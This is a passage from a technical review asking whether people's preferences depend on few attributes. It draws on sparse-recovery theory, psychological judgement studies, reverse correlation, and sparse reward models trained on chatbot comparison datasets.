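where c is a fixed positive number, 1/2 in the theorem of Yao and colleagues. The left side is the average squared effect of the error on the totals. In the usual version, "mostly" means that the absolute errors on all other attributes add up to at most three times those on the k attributes.

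An estimate that gives length one unit too much weight and number of caveats one unit too little has the error (1, −1), whose squared norm is 2. If both features are scaled to variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the error's average squared effect on the totals is 2 − 2ρ, which is 1 − ρ times the squared norm. A correlation above 0.5 therefore violates the condition with c = 1/2. The condition may still hold with a smaller c, but the guarantee is then weaker. Measuring the difference between the two weights takes roughly ten times as many comparisons at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and a hundred times as many at 0.99, while at 1 it can't be measured with any number of comparisons.

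Correlation makes it even harder to find the support, because the L1 penalty can select a wrong attribute even with unlimited data. Suppose a reader cares equally about sources and figures, which vary independently, and doesn't care about length, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. An estimate can then put a small weight a on length and take 0.6a off each of the other two with almost no loss of fit. This lowers the sum of absolute weights by 0.2a, so the penalty favours it. Lowering the penalty shrinks the weight on length, but the support stays wrong.

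This example violates a condition called incoherence. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for comparisons and rankings. In this version, each irrelevant attribute is predicted from the relevant ones, with more weight on comparisons whose outcome was uncertain. The absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1, and in the example they add up to 1.2. The paper proves that if incoherence and some other conditions hold, the L1 penalty selects no irrelevant attribute once there are enough data. For the penalty to select every relevant attribute too, the theorem requires the smallest nonzero weight to exceed a threshold of at least the order of √(k log d / n).

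Their simulations, with 1,000 attributes of which 30 or 50 mattered, are consistent with this. The method almost never selected an irrelevant attribute, but it missed relevant ones whose weights were too small. However, the differences were independent Gaussian draws, so the simulations didn't test correlated attributes.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to horse races in Hong Kong, with 2,879 candidate attributes that included recent form, jockeys and many interactions. The sparse model correctly predicted the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.6% for a model without attributes and 16.2% for one with all the attributes. These percentages would fit a test set of 229 races, in which the sparse model would have predicted six more winners than the model without attributes. Nobody knows which attributes matter in horse racing, so even a larger lead wouldn't show that the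 method selected the right ones.

An analyst can also estimate only the totals, not the weights. Baraniuk and colleagues take this approach to signals built from a redundant list of components, where many sets of coefficients describe the same signal. They prove that the signs of Gaussian measurements are enough to find the signal's direction, though they don't expect to recover the coefficients. For preferences, this would mean predicting a person's choices without deciding whether "long", "detailed" or "thorough" is responsible.

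### Attributes that never differ

If the two options in every pair match on some attribute, an L1 penalty sets that attribute's weight to zero, which looks the same as real indifference. A sparse estimate may therefore result from a narrow set of comparisons rather than from a person caring about few things.

Movva and colleagues call the attributes that vary within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences. They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, a newer dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Both projects asked people to start conversations that involved values. In PRISM, the answers within a pair mostly differ in style, tone and whether the chatbot will answer a question, for example about abortion. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether a travel tip suits a luxury or a budget trip.

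Movva and colleagues think this contrast comes from how each project produced its answers. PRISM sampled answers independently from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model to write four answers that reflected diverse values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, measured how much independent sampling misses. It used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In a survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied widely along both dimensions in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, almost all of their answers were secular and favoured self-expression.

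| Share of prompts with at least one such answer among four | Independent answers | Four answers written to be diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition. They trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare them with the original models. Models trained on choices between PRISM's own answers won only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. Those trained on choices between answers that a single model had written to be diverse won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment isolates the effect of the available answers, but it doesn't show how consistently people would choose, because GPT-4o replaced the human annotators.

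Individual annotators also make few comparisons, with a median of 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Identifying an arbitrary set of ten relevant attributes among 1,000 requires at least 78. A typical annotator's answers in either dataset are therefore too few to identify such a set without additional information, such as other people's answers.

### Choosing the questions

An analyst who can choose the pairs can fill gaps in coverage and break up some correlations. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues start from a fixed list of questions and calculate in advance how often to ask each one. In one of their examples, only one question on the list involves a certain attribute. If the list has 1,000 questions and the analyst picks at random, this question comes up once in a thousand times. Their method would ask it half the time, because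 it favors a set of questions that varies in every attribute. But the method treats every attribute as potentially relevant. When people give noisy scores, the bound on its largest squared prediction error is of the order of d²/n, where d is the number of attributes and n is the number of answers. This bound is no smaller when only a few attributes matter.

Adaptive methods also use the person's earlier answers. Once the error is down to 0.1, the current estimate correctly predicts 97% of the answers to random Gaussian comparisons, so the analyst learns little from most further questions. An adaptive method instead looks for a question that the person seems equally likely to answer either way. Without noise, the answer gives a full bit of information, and the number of questions can grow with log(1/e) instead of 1/e. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/e by 100 but log(1/e)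 by only three. Baraniuk and colleagues believe that adaptive thresholds can achieve this logarithmic growth for exactly sparse signals.

The number of dimensions still limits how fast any method can learn. Canal and colleagues prove that if people's favourite points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average squared error after n answers is at least d × 2^(−2n/d) / 17, whatever the strategy. The corresponding lower bound on the root-mean-square error halves every d answers, which is every ten answers in a known ten-dimensional space but every 1,000 in the full space of the running example if the analyst can't assume sparsity.

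Noise removes much of the advantage of adaptive questions, because the questions that separate similar candidates compare options the person values almost equally. An analyst who always asks the most revealing question in the table above, (0, 1), still needs about 500 answers to tell the two people apart with 95% confidence. If the noise level is fixed and the differences between options are bounded, the number of answers must grow as 1/e², whether or not the questions are adaptive. The upper bound that Canal and colleagues prove for one of their adaptive methods also contains a term that grows as 1/e².

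Adaptive questions can still save many answers before that limit dominates. Canal and colleagues tested this on 10,000 food items, placed in a low-dimensional space using 958,479 human judgements of similarity. They then simulated people who each answered 80 noisy questions, rather than asking real people. In four dimensions, their adaptive methods located people's favourite points more accurately than random questions did. But two older adaptive methods, which ignored noise when choosing questions, did worse than random questions analysed with a good model of the noise. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the simulated noise differed in shape from the noise the methods assumed.

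Much of the theory also assumes the analyst can design the measurements freely, as in *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025). For preferences, this would mean producing pairs with any desired difference, such as two answers that differ by 30 words and one caveat but match on the other 998 attributes. Canal and colleagues suggest that this is nearly possible for foods and drinks, where an experimenter can vary the proportions of the ingredients. When the options come from a fixed pool, their methods select the available pair closest to the ideal comparison.

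Language models can write new answers on request, so an analyst has more freedom than with a fixed pool of answers. But asking a model to change one attribute of an answer often changes others too. An answer with more facts is usually longer, and one written to sound traditional may also become more formal. If two attributes always change together in realistic answers, no choice of questions can separate their weights.

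## Evidence from studies of human judgement

Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured which attributes people use by fitting a weighted sum to each person's decisions. They call this judgement analysis. A researcher might describe 45 patients by the same few attributes, ask a doctor to judge each patient, and look for the weights that best reproduce the judgements. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of such studies, writes the model as

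judgement = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error

The X's are the attributes, and the β's correspond to the preference vector w. The judgement is often a number rather than a choice, so each answer can contain more than one bit.

Many people in these studies seem to use few attributes. But the researchers wrote the list of attributes, which usually has about ten entries, and the number a person appears to use depends partly on the model the researchers fit.

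### One attribute out of nine

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third used real films, with ratings for attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Afterwards, all participants reported how much each attribute had mattered.

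For each participant, the researchers compared a full weighted sum with several simpler rules. One rule puts all the weight on a single attribute. Another gives equal weight to every attribute that counts. A third uses only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
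|---|---|---|---|
| Used a single attribute | about half | about half | 15% |
| Correlation between fitted and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without single-attribute users | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

About half the participants look 1-sparse for homes, but some of them may still have cared about the other attributes. Suppose a person gives one attribute a weight of 1 and each of the other eight a weight of 0.1. If the attribute differences are Gaussian, the single-attribute rule correctly predicts 91% of their choices. The other 9% are easy to mistake for carelessness, although the eight small weights make up 44% of the total weight.

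The experiment also made it easy to rely on one attribute. The two homes always differed substantially on all nine, so a person could use any one of them to make every choice. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices between options with many attributes may have pushed people towards simple strategies, and that people may weigh attributes differently when choosing a real home.

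Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, make a similar criticism of older studies with more than 100 choices. They asked 239 people to make only 14 choices, each among three homes that varied on six attributes. The participants repeated the task a day or two later with different homes. Because each person made so few choices, Cash and Oppenheimer used a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's preferences partly from everybody else's.

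But their method can't count how many attributes a person uses. Each attribute had five levels, such as five commute times, and the model estimates how much a person likes each level. An attribute's weight is the gap between its most and least liked levels, as a percentage of the sum of these gaps over all six attributes. The gap is zero only if all five estimates are identical, which is rare with noisy data, so nearly everyone appears to use all six attributes. The single-attribute rule also fixes the count in advance, because everyone fitted with it appears to use only one.

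### Do people know which attributes they use?

If people could name the attributes that matter to them, an analyst wouldn't have to search for those attributes. The number of comparisons needed would then grow with k, the number of relevant attributes, instead of k log(d/k), where d is the total number of attributes. For a person with ten relevant attributes among 1,000, k is 10 and k log(d/k) is about 46.

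The correlations in the table suggest that people know quite a lot about their own weights. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, which only three of them made.

People's reports could correlate highly with their fitted weights without any self-knowledge, if everybody cares about the same attributes and knows it. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's 100 choices to an observer, who was paid for accurately estimating the participant's weights. The observers' estimates correlated less closely with the fitted weights than the participants' own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People's own reports therefore contain information that an outsider doesn't get from the same choices.

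Cash and Oppenheimer found a weaker relationship, with an average correlation of about 0.54 between fitted and reported weights. This isn't directly comparable with the result from Morris and colleagues, who correlated the weights across the nine attributes within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated them across people, one attribute at a time, so preferences that everyone shares don't raise their correlation.

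Part of the gap also comes from the fitted weights, which were less stable than the reported ones. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.47 for fitted weights and 0.76 for reported weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who applied their first-session preferences perfectly in the second session. The correlation for fitted weights rose only to 0.75, so 14 answers are too few for stable weights even without mistakes. They attribute the drop from 0.75 to 0.47 to people applying their preferences inconsistently. That drop includes random errors as well as real changes of mind, because the simulated people made no mistakes.

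The reported weights were nearly as useful for prediction. Guessing at random among three homes would be right 33% of the time.

| Weights from the first session | Choices in the first session | Choices in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 14 choices | 93% | 84% |
| Reported by the person | 82% | 82% |

The fitted weights do nine percentage points worse on new choices, mainly because the model had fitted some of the noise in the old ones. The reported weights don't have this problem, but they can't fully replace choices, because Cash and Oppenheimer still used each person's choices to work out which levels of an attribute that person liked best.

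Self-reports did much worse in a study of food. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then rank the attributes. The attribute they ranked first matched the one their choices pointed to for only 12.9% of participants, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Farber couldn't classify 53.8% of participants as using any systematic strategy.

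Farber's 27 answers per person are too few to conclude that people don't know why they choose a food. Suppose a person's two largest weights are 0.6 and 0.5, the differences are Gaussian, and the person never makes a mistake. With 27 answers, the averaging estimator puts these two weights in the right order only about 62% of the time. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices, so they asked for 100. But 27 answers are enough to spot somebody who consistently uses one attribute, so Farber's results do suggest that such people are less common for food than for imaginary homes.

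Reports also cover only the attributes on the questionnaire. As the PRISM data showed, others can matter just as much.

### Doctors, nurses and stockbrokers

A weighted sum often reproduces experts' judgements well. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* fitted weights to Irish family doctors' assessments of patients with chronic back pain. On average, the weighted sum explained 78% of the variation in a doctor's ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in their ratings of the risk of future disability.

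The weights changed with the question, as they did when people priced bets instead of choosing between them. The doctors gave more weight to mobility and current pain when they judged severity, and more to the patient's motivation when they judged future risk.

A weighted sum of symptoms can fit doctors' ratings well even if the doctors don't add symptoms up. For example, a doctor might rate a case as severe when two symptoms occur together and as not at all severe otherwise. If each symptom is independently present in half the patients, the best weighted sum still explains 67% of the variation in this doctor's ratings.

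Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, tested for such interactions directly. He asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in Standard & Poor's reports, then used analysis of variance to separate the effect of each factor from the effects of combinations. Both brokers relied substantially on combinations, so how they interpreted one factor depended on the others. Two brokers are too few to show how common this is.

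Studies of experts tend to be small because the work is tedious. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (Hancock, Mason and Murphy, 2012), eight doctors each judged 45 descriptions of patients who might have heart failure, which was enough to separate important from unimportant factors. Correlated attributes require more judgements. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, built its scenarios from real patients, whose symptoms tend to occur together. The paper notes that estimating weights then takes a large number of judgements, and that bored participants may start to judge differently. Films probably pose a similar problem, since a film with a good plot often has good dialogue too. This may be one reason the correlation was lower for films than for homes.

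### Rules that stop at the first difference

Some psychologists think people often don't weigh attributes against each other. In the best-known alternative, take-the-best, a person goes through the attributes in a fixed order of importance and decides using only the first one on which the options differ. When the rule describes a preference rather than a guess about a fact, it is usually called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way.

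Despite this description, a weighted sum can reproduce any such rule if the attributes are either present or absent. The first attribute gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later attributes can't outweigh an earlier one.

These weights are approximately sparse because the first accounts for 75% of the sum of squared weights and the first three for over 98%. A person who follows such a rule is therefore a good candidate for a sparse estimate, even if there are many attributes they might use.

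But such a person is also an extreme case of the problem with present-or-absent attributes, because changing the weights from 1, 1/2, 1/4 to 1, 1/10, 1/100 changes none of their answers. If they truly follow the rule, there may be no fact about how much more important the first attribute is to them than the second.

Marketing researchers have tested whether consumers follow lexicographic rules. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, developed a method for finding the order of features that best fits a person's ranking of products. Fifteen features have 1.3 trillion possible orders, which is too many to try in practice. But the pairs of products left undecided at any point depend only on which features have been used, not on their order, so the method can build up the best order from smaller sets of features. Fifteen features have only 32,768 subsets.

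Yee and colleagues applied this method to 339 people who evaluated smartphones and to older data on 201 people who evaluated computers, and compared the results with two weighted-sum methods. Some smartphone participants ranked every phone. Others first picked out the phones they would consider and ranked only those, which is closer to how people shop. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Inferring noncompensatory choice heuristics*, Yee (2006) reports that lexicographic rules could explain the behaviour of many of the smartphone participants and predicted new data better than some standard weighted-sum models.

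That result is better evidence that such rules are useful for prediction than that people follow them. A weighted sum with unrestricted weights can imitate every lexicographic rule, so it fits the original data at least as well. But it can be less accurate on new choices because it has more freedom to fit noise. With few answers per person, a restrictive model can predict better even if it is somewhat wrong, and the same is true of a sparse estimate.

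Simple rules also did well in computer tests that involved no human judgement. Across 20 datasets with known answers, take-the-best was correct on 71% of new comparisons, compared with 69% for adding up all attributes with equal weights and 68% for multiple regression. One good attribute is therefore often enough to predict facts about the world, but these tests didn't measure how people make decisions.

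### Few attributes per choice, many overall

Somebody who uses one attribute per choice may use several across many choices. A standard example for take-the-best is guessing which of two German cities has more inhabitants from nine yes-or-no attributes. The most reliable attribute is whether a city is the national capital, but it distinguishes only 2% of pairs. The next most reliable are whether the city has hosted a major exhibition, which distinguishes 25%, and then whether it has a football team in the top league, which distinguishes 30%.

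If the attributes were independent, a person would look at about four of them before finding one that differs between the options. Only one attribute decides each comparison, but each of the nine decides some comparisons and none decides more than a quarter of them, so the weight vector that reproduces all the answers has nine nonzero entries.

The number of attributes that matter rises further across different kinds of choice, since size and traffic matter for homes but not for films. Suppose a person makes 50 kinds of choice, each with its own 20 attributes, of which two matter. This person has 100 nonzero weights over all 1,000 attributes, so k log(d/k) is 230, compared with 46 for ten nonzero weights. The comparisons must also cover all 50 kinds of choice.

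Moral choices raise the further problem of averaging over people. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, showed people a driverless car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. The scenarios varied nine attributes, including the number of lives, age, sex, social status and whether the potential victims were humans or pets. From about 40 million decisions, the researchers estimated the average effect of each attribute. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in some countries, such as Japan and Taiwan.

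These are averages over a very large group, and an average can have many nonzero weights even if every individual has few, as in the example of 100 people with ten attributes each. The experiment contains little information about individuals, because a session consisted of 13 dilemmas, which provide at most 13 bits. Stating which of the nine attributes matter to a person takes nine bits, which leaves four for the direction and size of the weights. The researchers also chose the nine attributes, so the results can't show whether people would have cared more about something else, such as who was responsible for the brakes.

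### Recovering a mental picture from yes-or-no answers

Research on perception has come closest to applying one-bit compressed sensing to people. In a method called reverse correlation, participants look at images of random noise and report whether they see, for example, the letter S. No image contains an S, but some look slightly more like one by chance, and participants say yes to these more often. The researcher averages the images that got a yes and subtracts the average of those that got a no. The result is a blurry picture of what the person was looking for.

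This is essentially the averaging estimator, with pixels as attributes and the mental picture as w. It requires very many answers, as the theory predicts for an estimate that ignores sparsity. One experiment required 20,000 from each participant, which can take weeks.

Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2021), in *A Compressive Sensing Approach to Inferring Cognitive Representations with Reverse Correlation*, added a sparsity assumption. Like most pictures, a picture of an S is approximately a sum of a few smooth wave patterns, so it is sparse when described by those patterns. It isn't sparse when described pixel by pixel, because many of its pixels are dark. Roop and colleagues therefore measured how much of each wave pattern each noise image contained, averaged these amounts as before, and set all but the largest averages to zero. Their picture from 1,000 answers was about as good as the usual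 method's picture from 10,000.

These answers were all simulated. A computer compared each noise image with a stored picture of an S and answered according to the formula that the method assumes. Roop and colleagues also simulated an earlier experiment in which five people had looked for faces, basing the answers on the faces that the usual method had recovered from those people. They say that the method still needs validation on real data.

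The saving is about as large as expected. In a later version of the simulation, the images had d = 2,500 pixels, and keeping k = 64 wave patterns worked best. This makes k log(d/k) about 235, roughly a tenth of d. But the saving depends on the choice of patterns. When the hidden picture was a single dot, which takes very many waves to build, a different sparse method did better.

The same team later analysed the real answers of the five people who had looked for faces in about 10,500 images each. They estimated each person's mental picture from four fifths of that person's answers and used it to predict the rest. Accuracy was higher than with the usual method for all five. The largest improvement was from 56% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. This is evidence that assuming sparsity helps with human answers, but the effect is much smaller than in the simulations. Both methods used thousands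 of answers per person, so the comparison didn't test whether a tenth of the answers would be enough.

The best predictions came from keeping between 16 and 64 patterns, depending on the person. People's mental pictures may contain more, because when answers are this noisy, discarding small values improves predictions even if some of them are real.

In *Sparse Stimulus Generation Improves Reverse Correlation Efficiency and Interpretability*, Gargano, Rice and colleagues instead made the images themselves sparse, building each one from only a few patterns. They tested this in a simulation and two experiments with human participants. Their method produced better pictures from fewer answers than the usual one, and in most conditions it also outperformed compressed sensing. Participants also found the images easier to interpret.

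Seeing an S in random noise is not expressing a preference, and people may judge homes or moral dilemmas quite differently. Still, the approach has a direct equivalent for preferences, which is to show people pairs of options that differ in only a few attributes.

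## Evidence from language-model preference data

Chatbot preference datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons, and researchers can use software to find attributes in them instead of listing attributes in advance. In several recent studies, a few dozen or a few hundred features predicted people's choices nearly as well as a much larger set. But "sparse" means different things across the studies, and none of them compared sparse weights with equally well-tuned dense (mostly nonzero) weights. The results therefore don't show whether people care about a few attributes or care a little about many.

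### Thirty-two features for seven datasets

The broadest study is by Movva and colleagues, who analysed seven datasets. These include PRISM, Community Alignment, votes from LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
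2. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four active features out of 32.
3. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describe the feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Estimate each feature's effect on people's choices with logistic regression, holding length constant.

They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that the first answer's predicted score is higher in a random pair where people chose that answer than in a random pair where they chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The embedding's AUC in the table is calculated from their finding that the sparse features achieve 84% of the embedding's gain.

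| Predictor | Average AUC | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 sparse features | 0.672 | 0.172 |
| Full embedding difference | about 0.70 | about 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 0.766 | 0.266 |

Movva and colleagues report that the sparse features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain. Roughly two thirds of the remaining gap comes from the embeddings, which lack information that the reward model uses. The autoencoder loses relatively little when it compresses the embedding difference into four active features.

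The sparsity is in the differences between answers, not in anyone's weights, and the researchers chose the number four. The autoencoder's input does not include which answer people preferred.

Some results do concern the weights. In five of the datasets, 47 features (about nine per dataset) significantly predicted people's choices. An earlier study with the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5–10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict in six datasets. However, these counts depend on the amount of data, since a small but real weight can fail to reach significance in a small dataset. They also describe the annotators as a group, not individuals.

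The choice of 32 features was partly for legibility. Raising the number to 128 did not improve the AUC, but on Community Alignment it increased the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72. The extra features add little to predictions for the average annotator, though some may matter a lot to particular people.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and programming. They expected correctness to dominate choices on these questions, and text embeddings probably don't encode it. Their results therefore leave out correctness, which may be the most important attribute of many chatbot answers.

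### Are the features real?

A subset of Community Alignment includes annotators' explanations of their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 41 of the 47 predictive features as helpful. But the written descriptions capture the features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33 between a feature's value and a language model's judgement based on the description.

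To check the autoencoder, Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, keeping 32 components. On average, 4.9 of these had a description that passed their test, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features. This shows that sparse features are easier to describe, but this comparison didn't measure which set predicts choices better.

The estimated effects also vary with the dataset. The table shows how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

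| Feature | Dataset | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Goes along with violent or illegal requests | Anthropic | −14 |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |

LMArena voters disfavour refusals, while Anthropic's annotators favour them. Community Alignment annotators disfavour responses that bring up sustainability, although 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that people disliked the topic when it was irrelevant to their question. The weight on sustainability therefore depends on the prompt, which a single fixed weight vector w can't express unless the list of attributes includes relevance.

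Still, a single feature can have large practical effects. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Its accuracy on other tests barely changed.

Annotators differed most on paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The spread of individual weights on this feature was 0.42, nearly twice that of the next most divisive feature (0.22). Adjusting this one weight for each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points.

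This suggests a more modest kind of sparsity, in which each person's preferences differ from the average in only a few ways. If so, an analyst could learn the average from everyone's answers and would need only a few answers from each person to find the differences. But Movva and colleagues deliberately personalised only low-risk features, and acknowledge that less interpretable methods might gain more.

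### An L1 penalty on reward models

Yao and colleagues assumed that the weights themselves are sparse. They first simulated people with sparse preferences, for whom the L1 penalty beat unpenalised maximum likelihood, especially when few weights were nonzero. They then trained reward models on two real datasets: rm-static, which has 76,300 pairs of machine-written answers with human choices, and SHP, which consists of Reddit comments.

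In the first experiment, the researchers trained whole language models and applied the L1 penalty only to the final scoring layer. The table shows accuracy on test comparisons.

| Model | rm-static, no L1 | rm-static, L1 | SHP, no L1 | SHP, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

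The gains range from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. A curve fitted to the individual runs on rm-static gives a gain of 0.9 points for each of the two smaller models.

The L1 columns show the best of 13 penalty strengths, whereas the baseline had one setting, so the comparison favours the penalty. If runs with the same settings vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, picking the best of 13 five-run averages would overstate accuracy by about 0.7 points, even if the penalty had no effect. But accuracy stayed above the baseline over a wide range of penalties, so picking the best strength probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

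Training the whole network also makes sparsity in the final layer hard to interpret. Training can scale up all the features and shrink the final weights to match, without dropping any feature. It can also rearrange the features so that the preference lies along a few coordinates. A sparse final layer might therefore reflect the network more than the annotators.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Yao and colleagues froze a Llama-3.2-1B model and trained only the final layer, with 2,048 weights. They set the penalty to 0.5/√n without tuning it. Accuracy rose by at least 3 percentage points compared with no L1 penalty, and the support grew with the data:

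| Comparisons | Penalty | Nonzero weights, rm-static | Nonzero weights, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.018 | 4.5% (about 92) | 4.2% (about 86) |
| 3,200 | 0.009 | 7.5% (about 154) | 7.2% (about 147) |

### What the growing support can show

We should expect the support to grow somewhat between the two rows because the penalty halves. Some weights that were too small to stay nonzero under the first penalty can stay nonzero under the second. If people's weights are exactly sparse, the support stops growing once the method has found all the nonzero ones, but if the small weights never reach zero, it keeps growing. We can't tell which is the case from only two dataset sizes.

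Chance can also put irrelevant coordinates into the support. When all weights start at zero, an irrelevant coordinate enters if random variation pushes its gradient, the slope of the training loss, above the penalty. If the difference between two answers on this coordinate has standard deviation s, the random part of the gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.5s/√n, while the penalty is 0.5/√n. The √n cancels, so the share of irrelevant coordinates that enter depends on s but not on the amount of data.

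With s = 0.5 and uncorrelated coordinates, about 4.5% of coordinates would enter the support even if every answer were random, which happens to match the share Yao and colleagues found with 800 comparisons. Without knowing s, we can't say how many of the 92 coordinates affect anyone's preferences. But noise alone would produce about the same share at 3,200 comparisons, so it doesn't easily explain the growth in the support.

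The growth is consistent with approximately sparse weights. Suppose the kth-largest weight is k^−1.36 times the largest, and the method keeps every weight above a threshold. Halving the threshold then multiplies the number of weights kept by 1.67, as on rm-static. None of these 2,048 weights is zero, yet the ten largest make up 99% of the sum of squared weights. An exactly sparse vector with about 150 unequal nonzero weights could produce the same two numbers.

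These weights all apply to coordinates inside a network. Rotating the coordinates would change which weights are nonzero without changing any predictions, so even if the number of nonzero weights stopped growing at 154, that wouldn't mean people care about 154 things.

### The missing dense baseline

We can conclude that sparsity helps only if an L1 penalty outperforms its natural alternative, a well-tuned L2 penalty. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, and it shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The comparison is needed because both penalties reduce overfitting. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 coordinates, an unpenalised model can usually reproduce every training answer, including the mistakes, so almost any form of regularisation is likely to help.

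Yao and colleagues compared training with an L1 penalty only against training without one. Their settings included weight decay, which acts much like an L2 penalty, but it was very weak, and they set it to 0.1 without tuning it. In the usual implementation, each training step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay, here 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million. A full pass through rm-static with the 1B model takes fewer than 5,000 steps, so the total shrinkage is below half a percent.

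The gain of 3 percentage points is therefore good evidence that regularisation helps when data are scarce, but much weaker evidence that preferences are sparse.

### Selecting directions inside a model

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model from the features of an existing sparse autoencoder, each of which corresponds to a direction inside a language model. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. It then measures how far an answer's internal representation extends along each of the 256 directions and trains a small network to turn these measurements into a score. This network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39–108 million for the rival reward models.

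They tested it on two safety datasets and one on truthfulness, training on about 1,000 comparisons each time.

| Input to the score | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Sparse feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The selected directions perform as well as the full representation on these tests, but random directions come within three percentage points. The autoencoder's sparse activations do no better than random directions overall. The successful version uses 256 measurements, generally all nonzero. It therefore restricts preferences to at most 256 dimensions, which is closer to the low-dimensional view than to sparse weights.

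Accuracy also fell when Liu and colleagues kept fewer than 128 features on each side. Judgements about safety needed more than a handful of the autoencoder's features, even though they seem like they should depend on few attributes. Some of these features may be near-duplicates, so the number may overstate how many distinct attributes matter.

Liu and colleagues argue that sparse directions generalise better to new text. They used each reward model to filter a chatbot's training data, and the chatbot did slightly better with the selected directions than with the full representation: 79.9% against 78.7% on SafeRLHF, 60.4% against 59.5% on Red-Teaming and 65.2% against 64.9% on TruthfulQA. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

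### Sparse experts

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model made of several scorers, called experts. Each expert is a weighted sum of a language model's internal features, and a router weights the experts based on the prompt. The researchers added three penalties to the training: one for relying on many experts for a single prompt, one for leaving some experts unused across prompts, and one for experts giving similar scores.

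The sparsity is therefore in the routing. For a question about garlic, the sparse version gave 88% of the weight to one expert, but that expert can still use every internal feature. The table compares accuracy with and without the penalties.

| | Single scorer | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments (SHP) | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
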